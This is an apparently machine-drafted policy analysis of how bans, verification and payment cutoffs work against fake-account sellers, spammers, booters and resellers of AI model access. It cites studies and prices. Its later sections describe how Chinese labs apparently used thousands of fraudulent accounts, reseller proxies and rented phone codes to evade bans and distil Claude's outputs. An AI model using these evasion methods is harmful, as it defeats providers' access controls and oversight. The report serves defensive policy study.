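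UK Finance's figures show authorised losses rising by 19% in 2025, which seems to contradict the review. The main reason for the difference is that UK Finance counts a scam when the bank closes the claim, while Frontier Economics counts it when the victim made the payment. Someone who invested in a fake fund in 2023 and found out in 2025 appears in UK Finance's 2025 total. To compare periods fairly, Frontier Economics counted only losses that victims reported within six months. UK Finance (2026) objected that this misses many investment and romance scams, which victims can take years to discover.

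Both sides have a point. Excluding investment scams, UK Finance's total was £352 million in 2023 and £355 million in 2025, so almost all of the recent increase comes from investment scams, the category with the longest delays. But they are also the largest category, and nobody yet knows whether the rule has reduced them.

Some of the fraud may also have moved to payments the rule doesn't cover. Consumers' losses from international transfer scams rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025, after several stable years. That increase equals about half of the £73 million saving. Scam payments to cryptocurrency exchanges rose from about £59 million to £153 million, but they had been growing since before the rule took effect. Which? also reports a sharp increase in scam transfers between accounts at the same bank, which the rule doesn't cover either, though these scams cost only £9.2 million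 in 2025.

Prevention and administration cost payment firms an estimated £44–56 million a year, so the basic calculation gives a net benefit of £17–29 million. The result ranges from a loss of £4 million to a gain of £8 million after Frontier Economics allows for scams that victims hadn't reported yet and assumes that the rule caused the whole increase in international scams. Frontier Economics still considers a net benefit likely, because scams would probably have increased without the rule. The calculation also makes a large omission by leaving out the distress that victims avoided. The regulator planned to consult on the rule in December 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026).

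Frontier Economics found no evidence that refunds make customers careless, perhaps because only 24% of consumers knew about the rule.

AI misuse has no close equivalent to these rules. AI companies bear the cost of chargebacks, but the owners of stolen keys usually bear their own losses. If a criminal uses a model to write romance scam messages, the British rule makes two payment firms share the refund but requires nothing from the AI company or the social network where the criminal met the victim. Banks complain about this arrangement because 66% of authorised scams begin online. A victim could sue the AI company, but that would be much slower and less certain than an automatic refund.

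Automatic refunds would be hard to extend to every harm that involves AI. A payment scam has a known cost, and records show which firms handled the money. The harm from a model's answer may be hard to value in money, and the criminal might have obtained the same answer elsewhere. Stolen API keys are a better place to start, because the loss is a specific sum on one provider's bill. British banks refund almost all unauthorised card fraud. If AI companies had to do the same for stolen keys, they would have a stronger reason to look for sudden changes in account activity that suggest a key has been stolen.

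## What happens when platforms ban fake accounts in bulk?

Mass bans wipe out fake-account sellers' stock, but the sellers restock within weeks and charge about the same as before. In the best-documented case, Twitter disabled about 95% of the accounts that 27 sellers had registered. Two weeks later, 46% of the accounts that researchers bought worked on arrival. Platforms have had more lasting success by making each new account harder to open.

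### Why cheap identities cause trouble

A fake account is one opened under a false or borrowed identity, often in bulk and often for resale. Before most social networks existed, economists and computer scientists had worked out why such accounts are hard to get rid of.

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, studied communities in which anyone can escape a bad reputation by taking a new name. Suppose a trader can make $10 by cheating a stranger, and a new name is free. If people treat newcomers as well as established members, the trader can cheat, change names and lose nothing. Concern for his reputation will stop him only if he would lose at least $10 by starting again. The community can impose that loss by treating all newcomers badly for a while, which Friedman and Resnick call making them "pay their dues".

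Cooperation can survive if people distrust newcomers until they have proved themselves, but honest newcomers suffer because nobody can tell them from returning cheats. Friedman and Resnick proved that no other arrangement does much better in a large community where people can change names and sometimes make mistakes. New API customers face this kind of distrust when a provider keeps their spending cap low until they have built up a history.

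*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) is about computer networks with no central operator. Such a network might keep copies of a file on several machines so that no single bad machine can destroy it. This fails if one machine is posing as all of them. The network could ask every machine to solve a hard puzzle at the same moment, which one ordinary computer couldn't do for ten identities, but an attacker with ten times the computing power could. Douceur concluded that one party can always pose as many unless a central authority vouches for identities, except under unrealistic assumptions about equal resources and coordination.

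A social network has a central authority, the company that runs it, but the company knows only what a new user shows it. It asks for something that is easy to provide once and, it hopes, hard to provide thousands of times, such as a solved puzzle or a phone number. Ford and Strauss (2008) proposed a stricter test, though few companies would ask it of their customers. People would attend "pseudonym parties" in person, and each would get one online identity, which could still be anonymous.

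### Quick bans and the market for replacements

*Suspended Accounts in Retrospect* (Thomas, Grier and colleagues, 2011) examined 1.1 million accounts that Twitter suspended over seven months. Those accounts had sent 80 million tweets, about 73 each. Twitter suspended 77% of them within a day of their first tweet, according to the abstract. This figure covers only the spammers Twitter caught, so it makes enforcement look faster than it was.

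The bans changed how spammers worked. Fewer than 9% of the accounts formed relationships with ordinary users, so spammers had to reach strangers by mentioning them uninvited or posting on popular topics. But five campaigns that used a total of 145,000 accounts lasted for months. Spammers whose accounts were banned within a day needed a steady supply of new ones, which other criminals sold them.

For *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts* (2013), Thomas, McCoy and colleagues bought 121,027 Twitter accounts from 27 of these sellers over ten months, with Twitter's permission. The sellers advertised on their own websites, hacking forums and freelance job sites. The median price was 4 cents per account. The sellers delivered 90% of orders within three days, and some offered 48 hours of customer support with free replacements. Others were less reliable, and one tried to sell the researchers the same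 1,000 accounts three times.

The merchants could open accounts from infected computers around the world, so Twitter couldn't stop them by blocking a few internet addresses. The larger merchants had an estimated 10,000 to 20,000 internet addresses available on a given day. When Twitter asked for an email address, they supplied one from a fake email account, which cost around half a cent, so abuse of email providers made it cheaper to abuse Twitter.

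Twitter mostly judged accounts by their activity, and accounts awaiting sale had none, so it suspended only 8% of the dormant accounts the researchers bought. Merchants typically held accounts for a month before selling them, and one held them for nearly a year. They advertised older accounts as a better product because Twitter wanted stronger evidence before suspending one. Friedman and Resnick describe newcomers who earn trust by putting up with bad treatment, but a merchant with thousands of idle accounts can earn it by waiting, at almost no expense.

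### When Twitter banned the merchants' stock

The researchers trained a classifier on the accounts they had bought. It looked for patterns in account names, sign-up forms completed at the speed of a program, and the absence of things real people do when they join. In a year of registrations, it found several million suspicious accounts. In typical periods, these merchants had registered 10–20% of all accounts Twitter later suspended for spam.

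Twitter then disabled the accounts in growing batches and watched for complaints. Owners requested reinstatement for only 0.08% of the accounts, and Twitter judged 93% of those requests to be fraudulent. From this, Thomas and colleagues estimated that more than 99.99% of the disabled accounts were fake. The true figure may be a little lower, since honest users who had stopped using Twitter might never have appealed.

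The researchers immediately placed 16 new orders with the ten merchants they thought had the largest stocks. Of the 14,067 accounts they received, 90% were already suspended when they arrived. One merchant explained that "all of the stock got suspended", and another temporarily stopped selling Twitter accounts. Two weeks later the researchers bought 6,879 more accounts, and 54% were already suspended when they arrived.

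The merchants didn't noticeably raise their prices or take longer to deliver, but the cost of a working account rose and then mostly fell back. At the median price of 4 cents per account, a buyer who got no replacements would have paid about 40 cents per working account just after the ban and about 9 cents two weeks later.

The market recovered because the merchants lost their fake accounts but kept the infected computers, email accounts and software needed to make more. They could also change the patterns that the classifier relied on, and several had already done so during the study. Thomas and colleagues designed the classifier for past registrations, whose patterns merchants could no longer change, and recommended checking new accounts at sign-up, before merchants could sell them.

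Even a lasting doubling of account prices might not have deterred many buyers, because accounts were a small expense for them. The 27 merchants together earned an estimated $127,000 to $459,000 a year from Twitter accounts, while the spam and fake antivirus businesses they supplied took in tens of millions.

### CAPTCHAs

A CAPTCHA is a puzzle, such as distorted text, that people can solve more easily than software can. Companies put one on a sign-up page to stop programs from opening accounts. *Re: CAPTCHAs* (Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues, 2010) studied businesses that solve these puzzles for a fee, using either software or people who type in answers as the puzzles appear. One business was good enough at foreign languages to solve two CAPTCHAs in Klingon, according to The Scholarly Kitchen's *CAPTCHA* (2010).

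Motoyama and colleagues concluded that a CAPTCHA is more an economic obstacle than a technical one. By 2014, human workers charged only about 70 cents per thousand puzzles and got more than 95% right, according to Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues' slides, *Dialing Back Phone Verified Account Abuse*. Princeton CITP's *Cheap CAPTCHA Solving Changes the Security Game* argues that even a fee of a fifth of a cent could be worth imposing if it deters enough bad behaviour. The fee seems most likely to deter abuse with very thin margins, such as the pharmacy spam that brought in one order per 12 million addresses.

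CAPTCHAs slowed the merchants who sold Twitter accounts. Twitter required one when too many registrations came from the same internet address, and 92% of the merchants' attempts then failed. The merchants kept trying or used addresses that hadn't triggered a CAPTCHA. At Google, by contrast, the people behind abusive accounts solved 96% of the CAPTCHAs they saw, which suggests that they were paying human solvers.

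Email confirmation also added a small cost. Twitter accounts without it sold for an average of $30 per thousand, and accounts with it sold for $47, an increase of 56% but less than 2 cents per account.

### Phone verification

Phone verification adds more to the price because someone usually has to buy a SIM card to get a working number. In *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts*, sellers asked 10 cents for an ordinary Facebook account and between 45 cents and $1.50 for a phone-verified one.

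In *Dialing Back Abuse on Phone Verified Accounts*, Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues (2014) followed the trade in phone-verified Google accounts for ten months. They bought 4,695 accounts and examined 300,000 more that Google had disabled for abuse. The market price fell by 30–40% during the study.

Merchants had found free internet phone services that gave a new number to anyone who solved a CAPTCHA. At the worst point, one solved CAPTCHA could lead to 25 verified Google accounts. The phone check was supposed to make abusers buy a SIM card, but these services let them pass it for a fraction of a cent. Merchants also used short-lived numbers from India and Indonesia, probably supplied by people paid to receive the verification codes.

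Google responded in January 2014 by blocking the phone numbers that merchants were getting by solving CAPTCHAs. It also allowed only one account for each number from other known internet phone services and some Indian and Indonesian carriers. The price of a verified account returned to its earlier level. In April, the researchers bought 2,478 more accounts and found that the share verified through the most abused carrier had fallen from 80% to 12%. But the merchants had already found some new internet phone services.

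The timing fits Google's changes well, though other things may have affected the price. The effect also lasted longer than at Twitter, where the number of working accounts rebounded in two weeks. Google had made every future account more expensive to produce, while Twitter had removed existing accounts that could be replaced for a few cents each.

Google couldn't block every carrier that merchants used without also turning away honest users. At most of the worst-affected carriers, between 91% and 99% of the verified accounts were good. At a carrier where 98% are good, a complete block would turn away 49 honest users for every abuser. Blocking free disposable numbers would affect honest users too. *Your Code is 0000* (2023), which monitored 17,141 of these numbers for a year, notes that people also use them to protect their privacy.

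### What a fake account costs now

Sellers now often rent out a phone number just long enough to receive one verification code. The buyer opens the account, and the seller passes on the code. Trend Micro's *Can You Rely on OTPs?* describes this as a change from older businesses that sold finished accounts.

The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index tracks the price of these codes for more than 500 platforms. In the year to July 2025, a code cost an average of $4.93 with a Japanese number, $3.24 with an Australian one, $0.26 with an American one and $0.10 with a British one, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025). The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and photo ID rules.

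Strict rules in one country don't help much if a platform accepts numbers from everywhere, because buyers can choose the cheapest country. Such rules matter more on WhatsApp and Telegram, where other users can see the number and a foreign one looks suspicious. In the month before a national election, prices for codes in that country rose by an average of 15% for WhatsApp and 12% for Telegram. Facebook and Instagram prices showed no link to elections.

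Sellers can use the same SIM card on hundreds of platforms, so a ban by one doesn't make the number worthless. They recover the card's cost on popular platforms such as Facebook and Telegram, and everything they earn from the rest is profit. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index's *Methodology* includes OpenAI among the services for which sellers offer codes. If an AI company relies on phone numbers to keep out customers from unsupported countries, those customers can get past the check for perhaps 10 or 26 cents.

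When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with codes from one large seller and over 90% of the time with codes from another. Much of the difference came from the type of phone number. Platforms have learned to recognise the cheap virtual numbers that businesses buy in bulk, but a number from a physical SIM card looks like any other customer's.

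Finished accounts are still on sale too. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026), written for NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, reports their prices on three markets. The researchers also bought fake likes, comments, shares, views and followers on seven platforms in late 2025. They identified 30,011 accounts that delivered them and, five weeks later, counted how many the platforms had removed.

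| Platform | Average price of a fake account (euro cents) | Fake accounts removed after five weeks |
|---|---|---|
| VKontakte (Russia) | 71.5 | 96% |
| X | 1.3 | 82% |
| YouTube | 6.7 | 55% |
| Bluesky | 11.6 | 55% |
| Facebook | 8.6 | 39% |
| Instagram | 0.8 | 22% |
| TikTok | 7.2 | 4% |

An account on X, formerly Twitter, seems to cost less today than the 4 US cents that Thomas and colleagues paid in 2012 and 2013, even before adjusting for inflation. The comparison is rough because the sellers and account quality differ, but more than a decade of bans hasn't made these accounts expensive.

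The platforms removed an average of 50.4% of the fake accounts, up from 13% in 2024. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues suggest that higher account prices partly reflect stronger efforts to keep fakes out. VKontakte fits that explanation, but X does not, because it removed most of its fake accounts and they are still among the cheapest. Perhaps buyers won't pay much for an account that will soon be removed.

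Enforcement on X may instead have raised the price of fake engagement, which is what buyers really want. In 2025, a standard bundle of likes, comments, views and followers became more expensive on X than on any other platform in the experiment. Delivery also slowed across the experiment, with sellers delivering an average of about 77% of the fake engagement within three days, down from 96% the year before.

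Removing a fake account doesn't necessarily remove its activity. VKontakte removed almost all the fake accounts but left 70% of the fake activity. On Bluesky, all of the fake activity remained even though more than half of the fake accounts were gone.

### Billions of removals

Facebook removes fake accounts on a far larger scale. PPC Land's *Facebook banned 3.5 billion fake accounts in 2025, VAB analysis finds* (2026) reports figures showing that its parent company, Meta, acted against 3.5 billion of them that year. Yet Meta's estimate of the share of fake accounts among Facebook's active users has barely changed. Social Media Today reported that it stood at 5% for a long time and was down to 4% by the second quarter of 2025.

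In the third quarter of 2025, Meta (2026) removed 692 million fake accounts and estimated that 4% of active users were fake. In the fourth quarter, removals rose by 59% to 1.1 billion, but the estimated share of fake users also rose, to 5%. The most likely explanation is that more people tried to open fake accounts, which would raise both numbers.

Meta's count of removed accounts, like Anthropic's count of banned ones, is a poor measure of how well enforcement works. The share of fake accounts that remain is a better measure, although Meta estimates it itself and can't count fakes it doesn't recognise. A steady share of 4–5% could still mean that enforcement is working, because Facebook would probably have far more fake accounts without the removals.

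### People who come back

Studies of account markets count accounts, so we can't use them to estimate how many banned people return. Ford and Strauss assumed that a banned user would open another account, and some individual cases support that assumption.

Nelly Agbogu, a Nigerian businesswoman, found scammers using her name and family photographs to sell fake investments on several platforms. Whenever she reported one account, new ones appeared, according to *Spam and Online Fraud*. The scammers also blocked her, so she had to open another account to see their posts. Of the 50 accounts she reported to Facebook, 28 were still active in June 2020. The scammers had little need to replace the accounts Facebook left up, so her experience reflects slow enforcement as well as evasion.

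Organised groups can return in much larger numbers. In its *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), Meta describes removing about 9,000 accounts and other assets run by a terrorist organisation that was trying to re-establish itself on the company's platforms. A group like this wants to reach people and doesn't need to make a profit, so paying a few cents per account is unlikely to discourage it.

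User reports don't solve the problem either. When Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues reported a sample of the fake accounts that had survived for five weeks, no platform removed more than a quarter of them within five days.

### What bans can and can't change

Bulk bans shorten the life of fake accounts, so spammers have less time to gather followers and buyers get more accounts that no longer work. The list price hardly changes unless the platform also makes accounts more expensive to open, as Google did by limiting the reuse of phone numbers.

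Bans leave in place the demand for accounts and the equipment that produces them, and they create a reason to steal accounts from real people. *Consequences of Connectivity* (Thomas, Li and colleagues, 2014) identified 14 million Twitter users whose accounts criminals had hijacked. Like the hijacked email accounts that spammers use, these accounts already have an established reputation. The platform can't ban them without punishing the victims, and an AI company faces the same problem when a thief uses a customer's API key.

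Losing an account probably hurts a spammer more than it hurts someone who abuses an API. A social media account becomes more valuable as it gains followers, and a ban destroys that value. An API abuser doesn't need followers and gets equally good answers from a new account, so a ban mainly takes away any unspent credit and the higher limits that come with a longer history.

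## Does cutting off payments and suppliers work better than banning accounts?

Cutting off a supplier works better than banning accounts if abusers can't easily replace the supplier and enforcement continues. Repeated complaints to Visa severely damaged the online trade in pirated software, while the sellers of fake Twitter accounts were selling again two weeks after a mass ban. The same approach works less well against Chinese resellers of AI access, because their customers pay in yuan through Chinese apps.

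### The chokepoint argument

A chokepoint is a product or service that many abusers need and few firms supply. To find one, defenders list everything an abuse business depends on and estimate the time and money needed to replace each item. They then attack whatever is hardest to replace.

*Framing Dependencies Introduced by Underground Commoditization* (Thomas, Huang and colleagues, 2015) applies this reasoning to online crime as a whole. Early spammers had to do everything themselves, but their successors buy accounts, phone numbers and internet addresses from specialists. This makes crime cheaper and easier to start, but a shortage at one specialist can affect many criminals at once.

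Prices help show where shortages are possible. In Thomas and colleagues' list, a thousand solved CAPTCHAs cost $1–2, a thousand SIM cards cost $140–420, and $250 bought a month's use of at least 15,000 internet addresses. Anything that cheap is probably plentiful, so taking some of it away won't achieve much.

Web addresses are a poor target for the same reason. Luxury brands used the courts to seize tens of thousands of them from shops selling counterfeits, but sales continued largely as before because a seizure typically took two months and the sellers kept spare addresses ready.

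Payment is different because a shop that takes cards needs a bank, and banks ask merchants about their business. Thomas and colleagues considered payment one of the most fragile parts of the criminal economy, but they also warned that offenders adapt to every measure and that no single measure will end the trade.

### Three banks behind most spam

The evidence about banks comes from *Click Trajectories* (2011), by Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues. They collected nearly a billion web links from spam over three months in 2010 and used software to visit the sites.

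A single sale could involve many suppliers. One email sent by the Grum botnet advertised a pharmacy whose web address came from a Russian registrar (a company that sells web addresses). The pharmacy's website was on a server in Brazil, and its payment page was on one in Turkey. The customer's money went to a bank in Azerbaijan, and ten days later a package arrived from Chennai, India.

About 347 million links led to some 54,000 pharmacy domains, which belonged to only 30 affiliate programmes. An affiliate programme runs the shop, takes the payment, ships the goods and typically pays the spammer 30–50% of each sale.

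The researchers tried to buy goods from each major programme to find out which banks handled the money. They attempted 120 purchases with prepaid Visa cards, using a new card number each time, and banks authorised 76 of them. The card issuer's records showed which bank had received each payment. Only 13 banks received payments, and three of them served the programmes behind more than 95% of the spam.

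Registrars were concentrated too, since one Russian company had registered almost 40% of the domains. But a spammer could buy a new domain for less than $1 and choose from about 900 registrars. Opening a merchant account, which a shop needs to accept cards, took days or weeks of checks. Some intermediaries offered to process payments for shops, but the researchers couldn't find one that would start in less than five days.

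The 95% figure measures advertising, not sales. It also assumes that every site in a programme used the same bank, which was true of nearly all the test purchases. The researchers kept making purchases for another four months, and although many programmes changed banks, only one new bank appeared. This is better evidence of a shortage of banks than the 95% figure, because it shows which banks sellers used when they had to switch.

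Levchenko and colleagues doubted that anyone could persuade the sellers' banks to stop handling these payments, partly because selling the goods might be legal where those banks were. They suggested instead that the American banks that issued customers' cards could refuse certain kinds of payment to a list of sellers' banks, as they already did for some online gambling. Investigators could update the list with a few test purchases, faster than a seller could find another bank.

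### When brand owners complained to Visa

Brand owners soon tried a version of this. They bought goods from illegal shops and sent the evidence to the card network, which identified the shop's bank and told it to act or face fines. McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) tracked the results in *Priceless*. The researchers placed 429 successful orders with 40 programmes over two years, and had records of roughly 170 complaints, beginning in November 2011.

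In all but a handful of cases, a merchant account disappeared within 30 days of a complaint. Sellers also lost accounts for other reasons, which gives a rough comparison:

| After a merchant account went out of use | Drugs, no complaint | Drugs, complaint | Software, no complaint | Software, complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seller used another account at the same bank | 35% | 9% | 41% | 13% |
| Seller used a different bank | 47% | 78% | 41% | 50% |
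| No further purchase succeeded | 18% | 13% | 18% | 38% |
| Number of accounts | 141 | 32 | 44 | 16 |

After a complaint, a seller usually lost its bank as well as its account. Banks commonly held back 10% of a risky seller's revenue for three to six months to cover disputes, and a seller who lost the account would probably lose that money. In many cases, the amount could exceed $1 million.

Only software sellers became more likely to stop taking orders altogether, and 16 accounts are too few to be conclusive. The sellers' messages to each other are more convincing. One programme announced in November 2011 that its bank had stopped working and that it was closing while it looked for another. A member of a Russian-language forum wrote that "the sun is setting" on the pirated software business, and reported a week later that all the programmes had closed.

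McCoy and colleagues attribute this to persistence. One software manufacturer, which Thomas and colleagues identify as Microsoft, targeted every programme that sold pirated software and every new account those programmes opened. Even banks that specialised in risky customers had no reason to accept a client who was certain to bring another complaint. Drug companies were less thorough, and most pharmacies found new banks.

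### How the merchants adapted

Some sellers introduced what were in effect know-your-customer (KYC) checks to keep out the investigators posing as buyers. Fourteen pharmacy programmes phoned customers to confirm orders, and others asked for a driving licence or a prescription. The checks hurt the sellers' business. One affiliate complained that only about 10% of his orders were going through after a programme began asking for photo ID.

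Others made it harder to complain about them. Only a brand's owner could complain about its misuse, so two software programmes stopped selling the complaining company's products and kept using the same banks. Pharmacies began replacing Viagra and Cialis with generic versions.

Sellers also lied about what they sold. Nearly 90% of pharmacy payments carried the correct business category in 2010, but after Visa tightened its rules, close to 70% carried a false one, such as cosmetics or groceries. One software programme took payments through a Spanish car rental agency. These arrangements were fragile because a bank that discovered the lie could close the account without waiting for a brand owner to complain.

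A few programmes tried Western Union, PayPal or Bitcoin. These had little success for software sellers, because their customers were ordinary Western shoppers who expected to pay by card. AI resellers may not have this problem, because their customers already use other payment methods.

### Testing the argument on DDoS-for-hire

A distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack floods a website or home internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Booters are services that sell these attacks by subscription, usually for $10–300 a month. They resemble AI resellers more closely than spam pharmacies do, because they sell continuing access to an online service and many are small.

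Karami, Park and McCoy (2016), in *Stress Testing the Booters*, examined the records of three booters, whose combined total of almost 7,000 paying subscribers launched about 637,000 attacks. The booters took in about $92,000 in total, or 14 cents per attack. None earned enough to justify the $25,000–50,000 that a merchant account for card payments could cost, so they depended on services such as PayPal.

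The records suggest that the booters' dependence on PayPal mattered. At the two that accepted PayPal, 15% and 23% of registered users bought a subscription. The third, Lizard Stresser, accepted only Bitcoin, and fewer than 2% of its users paid. It was also in the news at the time, which probably attracted people who were only curious, but 42 of its 225 support requests came from people asking to use PayPal.

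In 2014, the researchers began reporting booters' accounts to PayPal, which investigated and froze them. They tracked 23 booters for about six weeks before the campaign and seven weeks after it began. The average lifespan of an account fell from almost eight days to three, and the share of time that booters were unable to take PayPal rose from 20% to 63%. Seven of the booters closed.

The others adapted by adding Bitcoin, hiding their web addresses from PayPal or asking customers to request payment details by hand. One used 22 PayPal accounts in those seven weeks, losing each after about two days, but avoided long interruptions. Karami and colleagues caution that they don't know whether the effect would have lasted. They also measured the booters' ability to take money but not whether the number of attacks fell.

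Two later studies did count attacks. *Booting the Booters* (Collier and colleagues, 2019) compared police actions using five years of data. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu and colleagues, 2025) examined an international campaign that began in December 2022.

| Action | Effect | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| PayPal froze booters' accounts, 2014 | PayPal unavailable 63% of the time, up from 20% | At least the seven weeks of monitoring |
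| HackForums, a hacking forum, closed its booter market, 2016 | Fewer attacks worldwide | 13 weeks |
| The FBI seized booters' websites, alongside arrests, December 2018 | About a third fewer attacks | At least 10 weeks |
| Police in several countries seized booters' websites, December 2022 | 20–40% fewer attacks | Six weeks at most |
| Police seized more websites, 2023 | Little change | None clear |

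Website seizures are a weak test of the chokepoint argument because websites are easy to replace. Over half of the booters seized in the first wave of the international campaign returned, typically within a day, and all those seized in the second wave did. The operators had kept their equipment, but their new sites received 80–90% fewer visitors, so they had lost many of their customers. The number of attacks still recovered, presumably because customers found other booters.

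The closure of the HackForums market is more encouraging. Many booters found their customers on the forum, which closed the market itself, without a police raid. The effect lasted only three months, about as long as that of the FBI's operation, but the closure probably cost far less.

Collier and colleagues also found that British attacks stopped growing while the National Crime Agency was buying search ads to tell potential customers that booters were illegal. Court cases against individual operators had no consistent effect.

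None of these actions ended the trade, but the better ones disrupted it for months, compared with weeks for Twitter's mass ban. The software campaign may have worked better still because Microsoft kept pursuing each new account, whereas the police usually acted only once.

### Suppliers of AI abuse

A reseller proxy needs accounts, a way to pay for them, internet connections that hide its location, and somewhere to find customers. Phone numbers are the least promising chokepoint because the sellers of verification codes serve so many platforms that an AI company acting alone has little influence over them. Even Google's restrictions on phone numbers only raised the price of accounts and did not make them scarce.

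A reseller that pays for access needs many cards, because using one card on hundreds of accounts would link them. Virtual cards, which are card numbers issued without a physical card, make it easier to get many numbers. Levchenko and colleagues used a similar service from their card issuer, which let them create a new number for every purchase.

The first six digits of a card number identify the bank that issued it, and some of the sellers McCoy and colleagues investigated later began refusing every card from issuers they associated with test purchases. The researchers had to find several issuers to continue their work. An AI company could similarly refuse cards from an issuer that appears on an unusual number of banned accounts, or require more proof of identity from people who use those cards. This would hurt some honest customers, since businesses use virtual cards to control spending.

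Persuading the issuers to help would be harder. A reseller that pays its bills causes no chargebacks, so its bank loses nothing by serving it. Banks acted against sellers of counterfeits because Visa could fine the banks, and it would probably take a similar rule to make them act against customers who break an AI company's terms.

A residential proxy network routes traffic through home internet connections, so a request from Beijing can appear to come from a house in Ohio. Some networks pay people for the use of their connections, and others use infected devices. If AI companies block these addresses, they may also block genuine customers in those households.

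Governments and companies have taken down several large proxy networks. In May 2024, the United States announced the dismantling of 911 S5, which had used more than 19 million internet addresses, and the arrest of the Chinese national accused of running it. A year later it seized the website of 5socks, which Thomas and colleagues had found selling 150 proxies for $25 a month in 2015. In January 2026, Google acted against IPIDEA, one of the largest networks, and estimated that this removed millions of devices from the network's supply.

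These are big losses for the operators, but the record of botnets suggests that others will replace them. As long as people own millions of poorly protected devices, somebody can assemble a new network. A takedown may still be worthwhile because fraudsters, hackers and AI resellers often use the same network, so one operation disrupts all of them.

Customers can also reach AI models through cloud companies and through aggregators, which offer many developers' models in one place. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, lists both among the routes that Chinese AI companies have used for illicit distillation. Some aggregators automatically obscure information about the user, which makes the original customer harder to identify.

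Resale of model access looks like the most promising chokepoint. Only a few large cloud companies sell the leading models, and they need the developers' permission. A developer can therefore require better customer checks in the contract, which it can't do with a SIM card dealer. An aggregator that loses access to a popular model also can't buy it elsewhere.

But closing one route isn't enough because, according to NSA, CISA and FBI, the companies running these campaigns spread their requests across several providers and switch automatically when one blocks them. The agencies therefore recommend that model developers, cloud platforms and aggregators compare what they see. Similarly, the campaign against pirated software succeeded because a seller who moved to another bank met the same complaint there.

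Resellers have to be easy for customers to find, so investigators can easily find them too. Feldman (2026), in *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence*, describes about six of them working from one office building in Beijing. Such resellers advertise openly on GitHub, Taobao and Telegram.

The closure of the HackForums market suggests that removing these advertisements could reduce sales for a few months. Microsoft owns GitHub and sells access to AI models itself, so it has good reason to cooperate. Alibaba, which owns Taobao, has much less reason to, because it is one of the companies that the American agencies accuse of illicit distillation. If resellers lost GitHub alone, many would probably rely more on the other two.

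### Legal action and payments in yuan

Feldman argues that Washington has the tools to go after the resellers. But many of them and their customers are in China, which makes this difficult.

American prosecutors can bring fraud charges against resellers who use stolen cards or API keys, but they can't arrest someone who stays in Beijing. They could have the man accused of running 911 S5 arrested because he was in Singapore. AI companies can sue for breach of contract, though a Chinese reseller may ignore an American judgment. A court order against an American hosting company or domain registrar is easier to enforce, but booter operators showed how quickly someone determined can set up a new site.

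Sanctions would put more pressure on suppliers. If the US Treasury named a reseller, American firms would have to stop dealing with it, and foreign banks that wanted to keep access to dollars would have a reason to stop too. Sanctions work best against a business with a stable name and a bank account. A reseller using hundreds of false identities could keep buying until somebody connected its accounts to the sanctioned name.

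Western companies could cut off payments to spammers because spam's customers were mostly in the West and paid through Visa or Mastercard. But a Chinese customer who buys access to Claude pays a Chinese reseller in yuan through WeChat or Alipay, so no American bank or card network handles the sale. A test purchase would identify a Chinese payment account that the United States has little power to close. China could close it, but has no obvious reason to enforce an American company's ban on Chinese customers.

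This objection is strong, but it applies only to the money resellers receive. A reseller that buys its accounts must also pay an American AI company, a cloud platform or an aggregator, none of which takes WeChat transfers from customers it refuses to serve. The reseller therefore has to turn yuan into a payment that looks like it came from an acceptable customer abroad. That step depends on foreign cards, foreign companies or intermediaries, all of which the United States and its allies can influence. Investigators could buy access from a reseller, send requests that the AI company can recognise, and trace them to the account and the card that pays for it. This would reverse the method in *Click Trajectories* by using a test purchase to find out how the seller pays its supplier rather than how it gets paid.

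Resellers can use cryptocurrency to get around some of these controls. Chainalysis' *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026) describes it as helping to facilitate the market. Booters' customers disliked paying in Bitcoin, but a reseller can take yuan from its customers and use cryptocurrency only to pay its own suppliers. Investigators would then have to look to the exchanges and card companies that convert the cryptocurrency into ordinary money.

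Pressure on payments also does nothing about access that resellers don't pay for, such as stolen API keys and free credits. These will become more valuable to resellers if AI companies make accounts harder to buy. Card issuers can't help with either, so the companies would need to protect keys better and give new accounts fewer free credits at the same time.

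## What has happened when AI companies banned abusers?

AI companies have banned large networks of accounts, but the organisations behind them have usually carried on. Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of illicit distillation in February 2026, and all three appeared again in its September report. In October, Anthropic said it had cut the reasoning that labs were harvesting from Claude by 90–99%. Most of the reduction probably came from changes in what Claude reveals, though bans helped.

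### The distillation campaigns

The first well-known case involved DeepSeek, a Chinese lab whose R1 model became famous in early 2025. OpenAI and Microsoft found signs that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models, and The Decoder reports that the two companies blocked suspicious accounts. A year later, OpenAI told American lawmakers that DeepSeek was using "obfuscated methods" to get around its defences, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026).

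Later that month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) described campaigns by DeepSeek and two other Chinese labs, Moonshot and MiniMax. Together, the labs had collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of fewer than 700 per account. Anthropic says it traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched details of Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of the lab's senior staff.

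The labs reached Claude through reseller proxies. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with other customers' requests, which made the distillation harder to detect. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one took its place. Just Security says this happened within hours, although Anthropic's post doesn't give a time.

MiniMax was still collecting data when Anthropic caught it. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. MiniMax could presumably change accounts just as quickly.

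Anthropic's September report covers new campaigns by the same three labs and four others:

| Lab | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million, May–July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May–July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
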